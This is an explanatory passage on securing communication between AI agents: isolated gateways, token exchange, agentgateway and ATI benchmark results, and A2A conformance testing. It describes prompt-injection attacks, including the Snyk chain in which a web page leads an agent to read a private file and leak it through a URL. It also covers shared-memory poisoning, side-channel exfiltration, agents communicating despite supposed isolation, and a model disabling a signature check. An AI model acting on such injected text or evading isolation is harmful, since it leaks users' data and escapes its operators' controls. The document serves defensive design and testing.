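Automatic fallback to 0.3 is harder to justify than support for 0.3. The travel company can choose to use 0.3 with a small hotel without letting its agent drop to 0.3 with Harbour. A sensible policy during migration would be to accept 0.3 only from named partners, for limited tasks and until a fixed date.

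Version headers can help Harbour set that date. Suppose 30 of its 200 clients sent 0.3 requests last month. If 27 of them have never used 1.0, they are probably waiting for an upgrade, and Harbour can choose a date that allows for it. The other three used 1.0 and then went back to 0.3. They may have reinstalled old software, or an attacker or a faulty proxy may have forced the change, so Harbour should contact them first.

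## Isolated gateways between agents and outsiders

Harbour could build its key checks, version floors and approval rules into every agent it runs, but then one forgotten update or one hijacked agent would leave a gap. A gateway puts those checks in one place. An isolated gateway is a separately run intermediary that is the only path between an organisation's agents and outside agents. It has to meet four conditions:

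1. All traffic between the organisation's agents and outsiders passes through it.
2. It runs apart from the agents, so an attacker who takes over an agent does not also control the checks.
3. It holds only the credentials it needs.
4. It refuses a request when a check fails or cannot run.

Vendors and researchers use "gateway" more loosely. agentgateway's *Introduction* describes the open-source product as a general-purpose proxy for web and agent traffic. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "MCP gateway" for software that combines many tool servers into one endpoint. A product can fit either description without preventing agents from connecting to outsiders directly.

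An ordinary proxy may forward traffic without checking the peer's identity or permissions. A registry vouches for agents before they connect, but their messages never pass through it. A firewall usually allows or blocks connections by address and port, so it treats a price enquiry and a cancellation sent to the same server alike. A sandbox limits what a program can do on its own machine, such as which files it can read. An isolated gateway normally also needs a firewall to block every other route out.

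### One request in and one request out

Suppose Harbour runs an isolated gateway in front of its booking agent, and the travel agent asks for two nights in Lisbon. The gateway handles the request like this:

1. It authenticates the peer by checking who issued the access token, who the token is meant for and whether it has expired.
2. It looks up the travel agent in the registry Harbour uses, and refuses if the registry has revoked the listing.
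3. It applies the version floor, which also excludes requests with no version header.
4. It checks permission for the task. This partner may search and book, but may not read other partners' bookings.
5. It exchanges the outside token for a narrow internal one that only the booking agent should accept.
6. It labels the message as outside text and removes content the booking agent has no use for, such as attached programs.
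7. It records the peer, the operation and the decision.

The first five steps follow fixed rules, so the wording of a message can't influence them. The sixth is weaker because a filter may miss a cleverly written instruction, and a label has no effect unless the software behind the gateway acts on it.

Suppose the booking agent asks an outside payment company's agent to charge the traveller €300. The gateway first identifies which of Harbour's agents is asking. It then checks that the registry still lists the payment agent, verifies that agent's card with a pinned key and applies the version floor. It also confirms that the traveller approved one charge of this amount. Before sending the request, the gateway removes anything the payment agent doesn't need, such as the traveller's earlier conversation, and afterwards it records what it sent. It labels the reply as outside text, as it does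 with any other text from outside.

The payment company cannot use Harbour's internal token because its own login server did not issue it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an Internet-Draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), describes how to obtain a token it can use. In agentgateway's implementation, the user's identity provider first issues a signed statement meant for the other company's login server, which then exchanges the statement for a token limited to that company's service. This works only if the payment company's login server already trusts Harbour's identity provider, so the two companies must arrange this beforehand.

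The gateway can't control data after it leaves. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, A2A peers are opaque, so Harbour can't verify what the payment agent does with the card details.

### The gateway as a confused deputy

A gateway serves many callers, so, like the booking agent, it can become a confused deputy and misuse its own authority on an outsider's behalf. If Harbour's gateway reads the booking system through a service account with access to every guest's records, the booking system treats each request as authorised and returns any record the traveller asks for.

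One way to prevent this is to tell the booking system who is asking. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, a commentary on identity products, distinguishes four ways a gateway can identify the caller to the service behind it:

| What the gateway passes on | What the booking system can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own service token | That the gateway is calling | Every request carries the gateway's full authority |
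| The caller's original token | Who the caller is | The token was meant for another recipient, and any service that receives it could reuse it |
| A header naming the user | The name, if it can verify that the gateway wrote it | Anyone who can reach the booking system directly can forge an unsigned header |
| An exchanged token | The user, the intended recipient and sometimes the agent | The login server and booking system must both enforce the limits |

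The last option is token exchange. The gateway sends the caller's token to a login server and receives a new one for a single service. For Harbour, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.harbour.example",
  "sub": "traveller-4711",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" },
  "aud": "booking-system",
  "scope": "booking:create booking:read",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500
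}
```

`sub` identifies the traveller, `act` the agent acting for her, and `aud` the only service that should accept the token. The token expires after 300 seconds, as in the worked example in agentgateway's *OAuth token exchange*. If the traveller asks for someone else's booking, the booking system can compare `sub` with the name on the record and refuse. An attacker who steals the token cannot use it at the payment service, and it soon expires.

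Some gateways leave out `act`, so the booking system receives only the traveller's identity. Trent calls this impersonation. It suits older systems that recognise only people, but an investigator could not tell afterwards whether the traveller or her agent made a request.

Exchanging a token doesn't by itself narrow its permissions. In agentgateway's example, the new token's `scope` field is empty, so only the audience limits it. The exchange also doesn't validate the incoming token, so the operator has to configure validation as a separate policy or rely on the login server to reject a bad token. agentgateway also caches exchanged tokens, by default for 300 seconds when the login server gives no lifetime, so a user could keep her access for a few minutes after Harbour withdraws her permission.

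Exchange also doesn't help when the attacker wants something the user is allowed to do. If hostile text causes the booking agent to cancel the traveller's reservation, and her token covers cancellations, the cancellation passes every check.

### agentgateway

Solo.io created agentgateway, and the Linux Foundation accepted it in August 2025 (Sun, 2025, *Solo.io Contributes agentgateway to Linux Foundation*). In June 2026 the project moved to the foundation that now also hosts A2A and MCP. Agentgateway handles A2A, MCP and ordinary web traffic in one proxy, and an operator can add login checks, access rules, rate limits and calls to an outside authorisation service.

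agentgateway replaces the address in an agent's card with its own so that traffic to the agent passes through the gateway. agentgateway's *Connect to an agent* shows this with a sample agent, though on protocol version 0.2.5. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Agent Card Policy* does the same for every interface in a 1.0 card. The change invalidates any existing signature on the card, so Harbour should sign its card after the gateway has rewritten it.

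Rewriting the card only changes the address that clients see. Someone who already knows the booking agent's real address can still connect directly, unless Harbour's network blocks the connection. agentgateway can therefore be part of an isolated gateway, but the operator has to supply the isolation.

The product advertises automatic protocol "upgrades/fallbacks" that prevent failures as MCP and A2A change. An operator that sets a minimum protocol version should confirm that the gateway never falls back below it. The product's sample log records each request's A2A method, such as `message/stream`, along with its route and duration, but not what the agents said.

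Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested agentgateway and six other MCP gateways, mostly in their default configurations. Four, including agentgateway, show the agent every available tool. The other three give it a search function and reveal tools only as it searches for them. The results below are for GPT-5.4 with no irrelevant tools added.

| | agentgateway | Average of the four that show every tool | Average of the three with search |
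|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks completed | 86.7% | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Successful attacks through the user's prompt | 43.3% | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Successful attacks through tools or returned data | 46.0% | 47.2% | 30.9% |

Search reduced indirect attacks by about a third, almost entirely because the model read about fewer malicious tools. When the attack was in data that a legitimate tool returned, the two designs did about equally well. A gateway of this kind controls which tools the model reads about, but not the text those tools return. The benchmark compares gateways only with one another, so it doesn't show how much any of them helps compared with having no gateway. Default settings probably also leave out access rules that a careful operator would add.

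Access rules can shrink the list of tools further. Red Hat (2025) describes an MCP gateway that filters the list by the user's permissions, so the model receives a list of only the tools the user is allowed to call.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

The system in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) comes closer to meeting the four conditions. It checks requests as they arrive, and its released version is a proxy that an organisation puts in front of each agent. The registry prototype in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* has the same initials, but it is a different system that helps clients find agents.

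Suppose the travel company and Harbour both used it. Each would run its own certificate authority, and they would exchange public keys in advance. A request from the travel agent then passes through five "planes":

1. Identity checks that the travel agent signed the request. The agent's identifier is a hash of its public key.
2. Trust checks that the travel company's authority issued the certificate, that it vouches only for its own organisation, and that the certificate is neither expired nor revoked.
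3. Attestation compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions.
4. Policy checks each database call that Harbour's agent makes while it handles the request.
5. Accountability adds each allowed call to a signed log in which every entry contains a hash of the one before.

The first four planes can block a request, while the fifth only records. Nguyen and Husain added the planes one at a time in a simulated federation of universities and measured how often each of 14 attacks failed. They ran most attacks 75 times, across five models and five wordings.

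| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with all the blocking planes |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transfer that has already gone through | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
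| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| Average of all 14 | 43% | 84% |

The fourth row shows how a check outside the model can block an agent's action. In one run without ATI, an agent at one university asked another university's agent to mark a student as graduated, and the second agent saved the change. With ATI on, the request passed the identity checks, but the policy plane refused the database write.

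The average is less informative because it depends on which attacks the researchers chose. Eight of the 14 attacks ended at 100 per cent, mostly because one of the planes checks specifically for that problem. The other six rose on average from 42 to 63 per cent, and almost all of that gain came from the replay and record-changing attacks. The rate for prompt injection did not change, because a genuine request can carry hostile data. A test with more kinds of injection would have given a lower average.

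Normal tasks succeeded about as often with ATI (92 per cent) as without it (91 per cent). But the policy rule that stopped the record change forbids all writes on behalf of another organisation, including hotel bookings. Harbour would need a more detailed rule, such as one that lets a partner create bookings and change only its own, and a more detailed rule leaves more room for mistakes.

The federation ran in one process, and the attacks involved only two of its eight organisations. The five models were older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and four of them also served on the panel that judged the results. The attestation evidence comes from the machine that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that machine can falsify it. The receiving organisation checks the caller's model and prompt in the released proxy, but the system tested in the experiments checked only the agent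 about to answer, so nobody has yet measured the version Harbour would install.

### When a check cannot run

The fourth condition, refusing when a check fails, is easy to overlook because it matters only when something else goes wrong. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested it on Oathpost, a system he built to check an agent's tool calls against a policy. Oathpost can run the check inside the agent's program, in an MCP gateway, in a proxy on the network path, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call.

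In 1,865 comparisons, the gateway, proxy and hook gave the same decision as the check inside the program whenever they could carry the request, except for a defect in the hook. When an argument contained an integer of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook failed to convert it and never checked the call against the policy. If the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but didn't record a decision; if it was set to fail open, the hook didn't stop the call and only added one to a counter of missing evidence.

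The check failed open by default, even for roles in "enforce" mode, so an attacker could switch it off by getting the agent to write one very large number. Shaw's study covers a single system, but any operator can look for the same weakness by checking what the gateway does when its policy service crashes, times out or receives input it can't parse.

Since a gateway that fails closed stops all outside business when it breaks, Harbour should keep a second copy ready to take over.

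A check also has to cover the right actions. Shaw's network proxy could not carry 367 of 1,540 test cases faithfully, in some cases because an ordinary web request has no field for a chain of delegation. He cites a separate tool, guardscope, that measures whether an agent's actions go through a control or bypass it.

### Valid messages that add up to a leak

Snyk Labs' *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) demonstrates an attack that a gateway could miss even if all its checks worked. Researchers at the security company connected an agent running GPT-4o mini to two MCP servers. One fetched web pages, and the other converted web pages or local files into Markdown, a simple text format. The user asked the agent to fetch a page the attacker controlled.

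| Step | What the agent did | Why the message looks acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched the page, which contained hidden instructions | The user asked for it |
| 2 | Used the second server to read a private local file | Converting files is that server's job |
| 3 | Used the first server to open a web address with the file's contents added to it | Fetching web addresses is that server's job |

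The attacker could then read the file in the web server's records of incoming requests. Snyk Labs gives no success rate. The second server also accepted any file path, a flaw its maintainers have since fixed. The fix limits which files an attacker can reach, but the same sequence would work with any private document the server is supposed to read.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why testing servers individually isn't enough. No message was malformed, and neither server contained the whole path from the hostile page to the leak. No component was responsible for the rule that would have prevented the leak, which is that text from the web must not authorise reading a file and sending it out. The paper's formal models of combined protocols produced more failures of this type.

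A gateway that checks messages one by one has the same difficulty. Suppose an honest user asks the agent to fetch a style guide, convert a local draft to Markdown and look up a reference, which takes the same three kinds of call. If the gateway judges each call only by its sender, tool and format, it has to allow both sequences or block both.

A list of approved destinations would help, because the attacker's address in step 3 would not be on it. This defence works well for an agent that deals with a few known partners, but less well for one that has to browse the web. It fails if the attacker can read what the agent sends to an approved site, for example on a public comment page.

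### Tracking where data came from

The gateway could also remember what the model has already read. Let *L* be the set of labels on the model's current context. Each time the model reads an item, the item's labels join the set:

*L* ← *L* ∪ labels(item)

In the Snyk case, *L* is {outside} after step 1 and {outside, private} after step 2. A rule could block any message to an outsider while both labels are present, or ask the user first. Step 3 would fail however the attacker worded the page, because the rule doesn't depend on recognising hostile text.

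The simplest version of this rule would also stop the travel agent from working, because the agent reads outside text (hotels' replies), holds private data (passport details) and has to send that data to a hotel. A usable label must therefore include who may receive the data. The traveller's passport number could be labelled "private, Harbour may receive", and the gateway would release it only to Harbour. Someone has to set those permissions, and a user who sees too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

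Once the model has read even one hostile page, that page could influence everything it writes afterwards, so the gateway also has to label all of that output as tainted. Operators can limit this by starting a new context for each task, or by giving the outside text to a separate model that returns only specific fields, such as a price and a date.

A few designs use parts of this approach. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tests a gateway that requires explicit labels on data transfers and allows each approval to be used only once. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) presents a scanner that graphs the tool sequences available to an agent and looks for those in which untrusted instructions could reach sensitive data and send it out. An operator could use the scanner to remove dangerous combinations of tools before an attacker finds them, but Snyk Labs, which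 sells security products, gives no detection rates.

Anthropic lets Claude's tool for fetching web pages open only exact addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, to stop attackers from getting Claude to build an address out of private data. Willison (2026) admired the design, but reports that a researcher later found an exception in it and used that to leak data.

The gateway also needs a record of the relevant steps. Many MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent, and a file read there never crosses the network. In the Snyk attack, steps 1 and 3 would pass through a gateway at Harbour's outer boundary, but step 2, which adds the private label, would not. To track origin properly, Harbour must also route internal tool calls through the gateway or have trusted software beside the agent report them.

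### Ways around the gateway

An organisation can install a sound gateway and still fail the first condition, that all outside traffic passes through it. In the simplest case, a developer pastes an outside server's address into an agent's settings, and the agent connects to it directly. Trent describes a Microsoft product that blocks agents from reaching MCP servers the organisation hasn't approved. He argues that companies need this as well as token exchange, because sending even a correctly exchanged token to an unapproved server leaks data.

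Connections through shared tools are harder to notice. Suppose Harbour isolates its accounting agent from all outsiders, but that agent and the booking agent share a support-ticket system in which customers can read and write tickets. An attacker can put instructions in a ticket, and the accounting agent can include data in its reply. No A2A message crosses the boundary, so the gateway has nothing to check.

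An attack can persist in agents' shared memory. For example, Harbour's booking agent reads a hostile message on Monday and saves a summary to notes that the company's agents share. On Thursday the accounting agent reads the summary as a colleague's note. The gateway labelled the original message as outside text, but the label survives only if the memory system stores it. *AgentKernel* (2026) observes that the published designs of two memory systems, MemOS and MemoryOS, focus on capacity and retrieval rather than such labels.

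Agents can also communicate through side channels, which are signals carried by something other than a message's content. Suppose a hijacked agent is allowed to open any of 1,024 pages, and the attacker can see which one it opens. Each choice conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A 16-digit card number contains at most about 53 bits, so the agent can send one in six ordinary page requests. The gateway could slow the leak by limiting the number of requests, but the leak would be hard to eliminate.

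METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. An operator should therefore test isolation instead of inferring it from a network diagram. Harbour could switch the gateway off and confirm that its agents can't reach an outside test server by any route, including domain name lookups. It could also send the booking agent a message containing a unique, harmless phrase, then search other agents' memories and logs for it. If the phrase appears without its label, the isolation has failed. These tests find accidental paths much more reliably than channels an attacker has hidden.

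### Delay, cost, concentrated secrets and encryption

The checks add little delay compared with the time a model takes. Nguyen and Husain measured about 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, but in a single process with no network. Shaw's figures are more realistic because they include a policy service and a database write, although everything ran on one laptop. The median decision took 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent's program, 54.7 through the network proxy and 91.8 through the MCP gateway. A task with 40 tool calls would therefore take about two seconds longer through the gateway than with the check inside the program, which is tolerable for a hotel booking but perhaps not for a live conversation.

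A gateway's cost depends on its design as well as the price of the software. In *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues added 1,500 irrelevant tools. Gateways that show every tool then used an average of 233,300 tokens (the units of text providers charge for) per turn, while those with search used 12,600. Without the extra tools, the two kinds used nearly the same number of tokens, and the gateways that show everything were faster. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them current. A company with one agent and one partner can probably do without a gateway, since a pinned key and a version floor in the client give it much of the same protection. A gateway makes more sense for a company with many agents, which would otherwise have to maintain the same rules in each one.

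A more serious objection is that a gateway gathers many secrets in one place. Posta (2026), in *Agentgateway adds token exchange, jwt-assertion, and Entra OBO*, replies that it is worse for every agent to keep its own credentials. The company then has many stores to protect and no consistent record of how the credentials are used, and an agent that can read its own files may reveal a secret in a conversation. Posta is promoting the product, but the argument can be stated more exactly. Suppose 20 agents hold five credentials each, and each agent has a probability *p* of being taken over in a given year. The expected number of stolen credentials is 20 × 5 × *p* = 100*p*. If a gateway holds all 100 and has a probability *q* of being taken over, the expected number is 100*q*.

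On average, the gateway does better if it is harder to break into than a single agent. This seems likely if no language model in the gateway reads outsiders' text while holding credentials. The worst case is still worse with a gateway, because an attacker who breaks in gets all 100. Harbour can reduce that loss by using short-lived tokens, running separate gateways for bookings and payments, and keeping the gateway's own keys in a hardware security device.

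*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends end-to-end encryption for sensitive messages so that proxies and other intermediaries can't read them, but a gateway has to read messages to filter or label them. This conflict is milder when the gateway belongs to one of the two parties. If the travel agent encrypts its message for Harbour and Harbour's own gateway decrypts it, no third party has read it, though more of Harbour's staff and software could. If an outside company hosts the gateway, that company can read every message the gateway decrypts.

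The agents can also limit encryption to the most sensitive fields. The travel agent could encrypt the card number for the payment agent and leave the dates, price and recipient readable. Harbour's gateway could then apply most of its rules without access to the card number. An encrypted field could also hide stolen data or hostile instructions, so the gateway should accept one only in an expected place, from a known sender to a named recipient.

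## What a conformance suite tests

A gateway, a version floor or a signature check protects an organisation only if the software that implements it works as intended. Developers test this partly with a conformance suite, a set of tests that checks whether an implementation behaves as a specification requires. Passing the suite does not prove that an implementation is secure or that it will work with other implementations.

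An implementation conforms if it follows the specification's rules. Two implementations interoperate if they can complete an exchange with each other. An implementation is secure if it still protects data and permissions when an attacker with stated abilities interferes. Each property can occur without the other two:

| Implementation | Conforms? | Interoperates? | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.0 server that asks for no login and has 0.3 support turned off | Yes | Not with 0.3 clients | Not if it holds private data |
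| Two in-house agents that both write `capabilities` as a list and accept any caller | No, because A2A defines it as an object | Yes, with each other | No |
| A server that accepts only one company's certificates and replies in a private format | No | Not with ordinary A2A clients | Yes, against outsiders |

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a guide on Google's developer forum, shows that two programs can each conform to their own version of the protocol and still fail to interoperate. It pairs a 0.3 client and a 1.0 client with three servers: one on 0.3, one on 1.0 with default settings, and one on 1.0 with 0.3 compatibility turned on. Five of the six pairings worked. The 0.3 client failed against the default 1.0 server before sending a message, because it looked for a `url` at the top level of the card and version 1.0 had moved that field into the list of interfaces.

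Software can follow the A2A protocol and still leak secrets. The A2A project's own command-line client, released in October 2026, loads a settings file called `.env` from the current folder when it starts, according to *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026). If the client can't parse the file, it prints the whole file in its error message. Developers often keep passwords and API keys in such files. A2A has no rule about settings files, so a conformance test would not check for this.

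### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The A2A Protocol specification marks its rules with capitalised keywords that have fixed meanings in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something an implementer may leave out for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

The project's compatibility kit treats MUST, SHOULD and MAY requirements differently, according to SkillsMP's *run-tck*, a copy of the kit's user guide. Failing a MUST test blocks compatibility. The kit reports a failed SHOULD test as an expected failure, which doesn't block compatibility. It skips a MAY test if the agent's card doesn't declare the feature, so a simple agent can pass after far fewer tests than a complex one.

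Several of the protections that matter most for trust are not MUST requirements. A client should validate the server's certificate and verify a card's signature, but one that does neither can still conform. Some MUST rules are conditional. Vectara quotes the rule that servers must authenticate every request according to the "declared authentication requirements" in their cards. If a server's card declares none, a test has no authentication requirement to check.

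A conformance suite cannot fail an implementation for omitting something the specification doesn't require. A2A doesn't require servers to set a minimum protocol version, so a server that accepts payments over version 0.3 can pass. The effect is visible in *a2a elixir*, a library for the Elixir programming language, whose developers run the compatibility kit on every change yet list card signatures, OAuth flows and version negotiation as not implemented.

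An organisation can add its own stricter rules, as long as it doesn't present them as part of A2A. Lumar's commercial checker, documented in *A2A agent card*, flags cards signed with an example key from a published internet standard. Anyone can look up the private half of such a key and sign a card with it. Lumar labels this check as its own, since no specification requires it. The checker accepts unsigned cards.

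### The A2A project's tools

The project has four tools that developers can use to test an agent or an SDK:

| Tool | What it sends | What it observes | Security checks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Requests to one running agent | The raw replies, beside a validation report | None |
| Integration Test Kit | One instruction that passes through a chain of agents | Whether every agent in the chain took part | None |
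| Technology Compatibility Kit | Requests to one running server | Whether each reply meets a numbered requirement | Authentication, versions and card signing |
| Command-line client | A request for a card, or a message | Whether the card parses and the task completes | Format of the login declarations |

The Inspector is a web page for finding mistakes by hand. Ghumare recommends using it to check the agent's card before writing the agent's logic, because the first bug is almost always in the card. He also describes sample programs in the SDKs that run a 1.0 server against a 1.0 client and a 0.3 client, which developers can use to easily check their compatibility settings.

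The Integration Test Kit tests SDKs against one another. According to a2aproject's *ITK* (2026), the test runner sends a nested instruction to the first agent. That agent reads the next agent's card, connects to it and forwards the rest of the instruction. When the chain ends, the replies travel back and the runner checks the trace. The kit plans a route that uses every connection exactly once in each direction. With three agents, one such route is 1→2→1→3→2→3→1. The kit can test ordinary messages, streaming, notifications, and reconnecting to a running task and cancelling it.

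In May 2026 the kit had ready-made reference agents only for Python and Go, each in versions 0.3 and 1.0. Developers could test an unfinished TypeScript SDK against these agents, but the kit had only placeholders for Java and .NET and nothing for Rust. On 9 June, kabir (2026) added a Java agent in *feat*.

The Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK) comes closest to a strict conformance suite because it links each test to a requirement. It lagged behind the protocol, however. In *Refactoring*, a code change proposed in January 2026, maeste (2026) laid out a kit for version 1.0. In April, a month after the 1.0 specification froze, a2aproject's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* still described tests for 0.3.0. The run guide now calls for a 1.0 card.

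A test suite can also have bugs that make it too lenient. SkillsMP's *update-a2a-spec*, a copy of the kit's maintenance guide, describes one. If the specification renames a group of data types and nobody updates the kit to match, the kit can no longer find the rules for nested data. It falls back to rules that accept almost anything, so malformed replies pass without a warning.

### Testing what an implementation should refuse

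Most of the Integration Test Kit's scenarios check that features work. Security depends more on negative tests, which check that an implementation refuses invalid input. Tests for incorrect behaviour and for card validation were still on the kit's list of future work in May, and its documentation mentions no tests of signatures, logins or version headers.

According to the compatibility kit's maintenance guide, contributors should write raw web requests when a test needs an unusual version header, an invalid method or a malformed payload. They can therefore test whether a server that supports only version 1.0 returns an error when the version header is missing.

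Bad signatures are harder for this kit to test because it acts as the client. It can check the signature on a server's card, but the dangerous mistake is made by a client that accepts a forged card. To find that mistake, a tester has to run a dishonest server. The travel company could serve its own agent four bad cards:

- Harbour's card with a changed endpoint and the original signature
- the same card with the signature deleted
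- a card with a valid signature from an unknown key, and a `jku` address that leads to that key
- an old, correctly signed card that offers only 0.3

A client with a pinned key and a version floor of 1.0 should refuse all four. *dummy-a2a*, an independent test agent, applies the same idea to ordinary errors. A developer sends it a keyword such as `fail` or `stream` and checks how the client handles the result.

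Testing whether a server refuses unauthorised task requests requires two accounts. One traveller creates a task, and a second traveller asks for it by its identifier. The server should refuse, and Ghumare adds that it should give the same answer as for a task that doesn't exist. Otherwise an attacker could try many identifiers and learn which ones are real. The kit has a file of authentication requirements, but its guides do not describe a test with two users. Harbour would have to write one, because only Harbour knows which traveller may see which booking.

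Other developers have started to fill these gaps. UltraSkye's *a2a-compliance* combines conformance tests with a security audit. UltraSkye presents it as a companion to the official kit and claims, based on its own comparison, that it covers attacks the official kit leaves out.

### The number of combinations

Even without an attacker, the number of combinations is large. Each of the six official SDKs can be the client or the server, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 ordered pairs. There are three transports, and either side can use version 0.3 or 1.0, which gives four version combinations. If every SDK supported everything, the total would be

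6 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 432

The real number is below 432 because some SDKs don't support every transport or old version. The Integration Test Kit's four reference agents have 4 × 3 = 12 connections, counting each direction separately and excluding agents messaging themselves. Over three transports, that makes 36 pairings, about 8 per cent of 432.

A common way to reduce the number of tests is to test every SDK against one reference. If the reference is Python, 11 of the 36 SDK pairs include it, which covers 11 × 12 = 132 pairings and leaves out 300. Those 300 can contain bugs even when every test passes. Suppose library A writes `"streaming": false` into its signed cards, as A2A allows, and library B wrongly drops the field when it is false before checking a signature. The Python client verifies A's card, and B verifies the Python server's card because it has streaming turned on. Verification fails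 only when B's client connects to A's server, a pairing the tests don't cover.

The 432 pairings also don't cover differences in features and settings. Testing the kit's four kinds of interaction in each pairing would take 1,728 tests, and varying the login method or turning on signatures would add more. It makes sense to test the pairings that partners use first, and then those that involve signed cards or payments.

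### What published cards show

APIs.io, a catalogue of web services, has measured how well published agent cards follow the standard. Lane (2026) explains in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* that in July 2026 APIs.io requested a card from each of the 22,341 web hosts named in its catalogue, at both the current and the pre-0.3 address. Of these hosts, 20,185 answered, and APIs.io graded the cards it found. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* gives the figures for September.

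| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers with a card | 65 | 421 |
| Cards that passed every structural check | 10 (15%) | 258 (61%) |
| Cards that failed a basic structural check | 41 | 124 |
| Cards still at the old address | 15 | 36 |

By 16 November the number of conformant cards had risen to 934, according to API Evangelist's *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (2026). The pass rate is unknown without the total number of cards on the same date.

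The pass rates may also be unreliable, because APIs.io seems to have mixed up two versions of the standard. It says it grades cards against version 1.0, but it treats `supportedInterfaces`, which version 1.0 requires, as a mistake for `additionalInterfaces`. Ten of the first 14 cards on the September list of conformant cards declare version 0.3. The grading may therefore have failed some correct 1.0 cards and passed many that a strict 1.0 client would reject.

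APIs.io found a related problem with its own card in October. Its catalogue had counted the card as present, but the new command-line client rejected it. The card declared version 0.3 and listed two OAuth flows under one login scheme, where the 1.0 client expected one flow. Many such errors are easy to fix. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) reports one omission that affected dozens of providers.

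Even a perfect card doesn't show that an A2A agent exists. Lane found that two of the ten cards that passed in July, from the software company Pydantic and the music archive Phish.in, led to MCP servers. In *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, published in November, Lane (2026) wrote that most of the companies in his series published a card with one generic skill, served by the company that hosts their documentation. These companies may not have built an agent.

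A valid card is even weaker evidence of security. Harbour's card could pass every structural check while its server let any logged-in guest read every booking. A carefully protected service could also have a badly formed card. Conformance data on cards helps estimate how many agents a client can reach, but not how many it can use safely.

### Who ran the tests, and on what

A conformance result is self-declared if the developer or operator ran the tests and reported the outcome. The compatibility kit produces its reports on the machine where it runs, and whoever runs it can limit the run to MUST tests or one transport. The run guide also explains how to leave out individual tests, because some can hang when the server has a bug. There are good reasons for these options, but "all tests passed" tells customers very little if the operator deselected a failing test.

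The Integration Test Kit's public dashboard is more open, but it isn't independent either, because each SDK's own project runs the tests overnight and the dashboard collects the results. An independent tester would choose the tests, run them and publish the failures. APIs.io does this for cards, though its grading error shows that an outside tester can be wrong too.

OpenAgenet admits an agent only if it passes checks by the registrar and Root, so it doesn't rely on the applicant's own assessment. By contrast, anyone can publish an A2A card, even one that would fail the compatibility kit. OpenAgenet's checks cover who controls an agent and whether its files are intact, but not how it handles messages, so an agent could pass them all and still mishandle a missing version header. A fraudster's agent could also handle every header correctly.

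A pass applies only to one build, one configuration and one date, whoever runs the tests. In *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, turning on the `enable_v0_3_compat` setting and adding a 0.3 entry to the card made the same server software usable by a 0.3 client. The compatibility kit's guide uses `http://localhost:9999` as its example address, which is an unencrypted connection on the developer's own machine. A pass there can't confirm that the production server uses HTTPS, which the specification requires. A useful report would therefore state the software build, its settings, the exact versions of the specification and the tests, any tests left out, and the date. Harbour should also repeat the run after each SDK update.

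### Why passing tests are weaker evidence for a model

Server code that rejects a request with a missing version header will normally reject the same request every time, so repeating a test that passed adds little. Ordinary code can still fail on an input nobody tried, as Shaw's hook did with very large integers. A language model may respond differently to the same text, so a tester has to repeat the test to estimate how often the model fails.

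Suppose Harbour sends its booking agent 40 independent test messages containing hostile instructions, and the agent ignores them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

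The agent could therefore still fail about 7 per cent of the time. If all of Harbour's 200 bookings an hour carried messages like those in the test, that would mean about 14 failures an hour. For large *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so a lower limit requires many more trials:

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

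The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the messages the agent will receive. Forty rewordings of one attack are closer to a test of one idea than of forty. Claude Sonnet 5 kept a server's key protection in all 30 of Han's attempts. A tester who saw only those attempts would have reported an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the failure rate, but that figure would not have predicted how readily the model disabled a signature check.

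Attackers also choose their messages deliberately. Even ten messages picked at random would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one success against an agent that failed 7 per cent of the time. An attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next message does better, and needs only one wording that works reliably. Harbour can hire testers who adapt in the same way. If they fail, Harbour learns how much effort they spent without success, but it can't convert that into a failure rate for the next attacker.

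## Checking security properties against specifications and software

A conformance suite tests only the rules in a specification, using messages its developers thought to try. If the specification has no rule against an agent passing on permissions it never had, the suite can miss an agent that does so through a series of valid messages. To find such failures, researchers state a security property exactly and have a program search for a sequence of steps that violates it.

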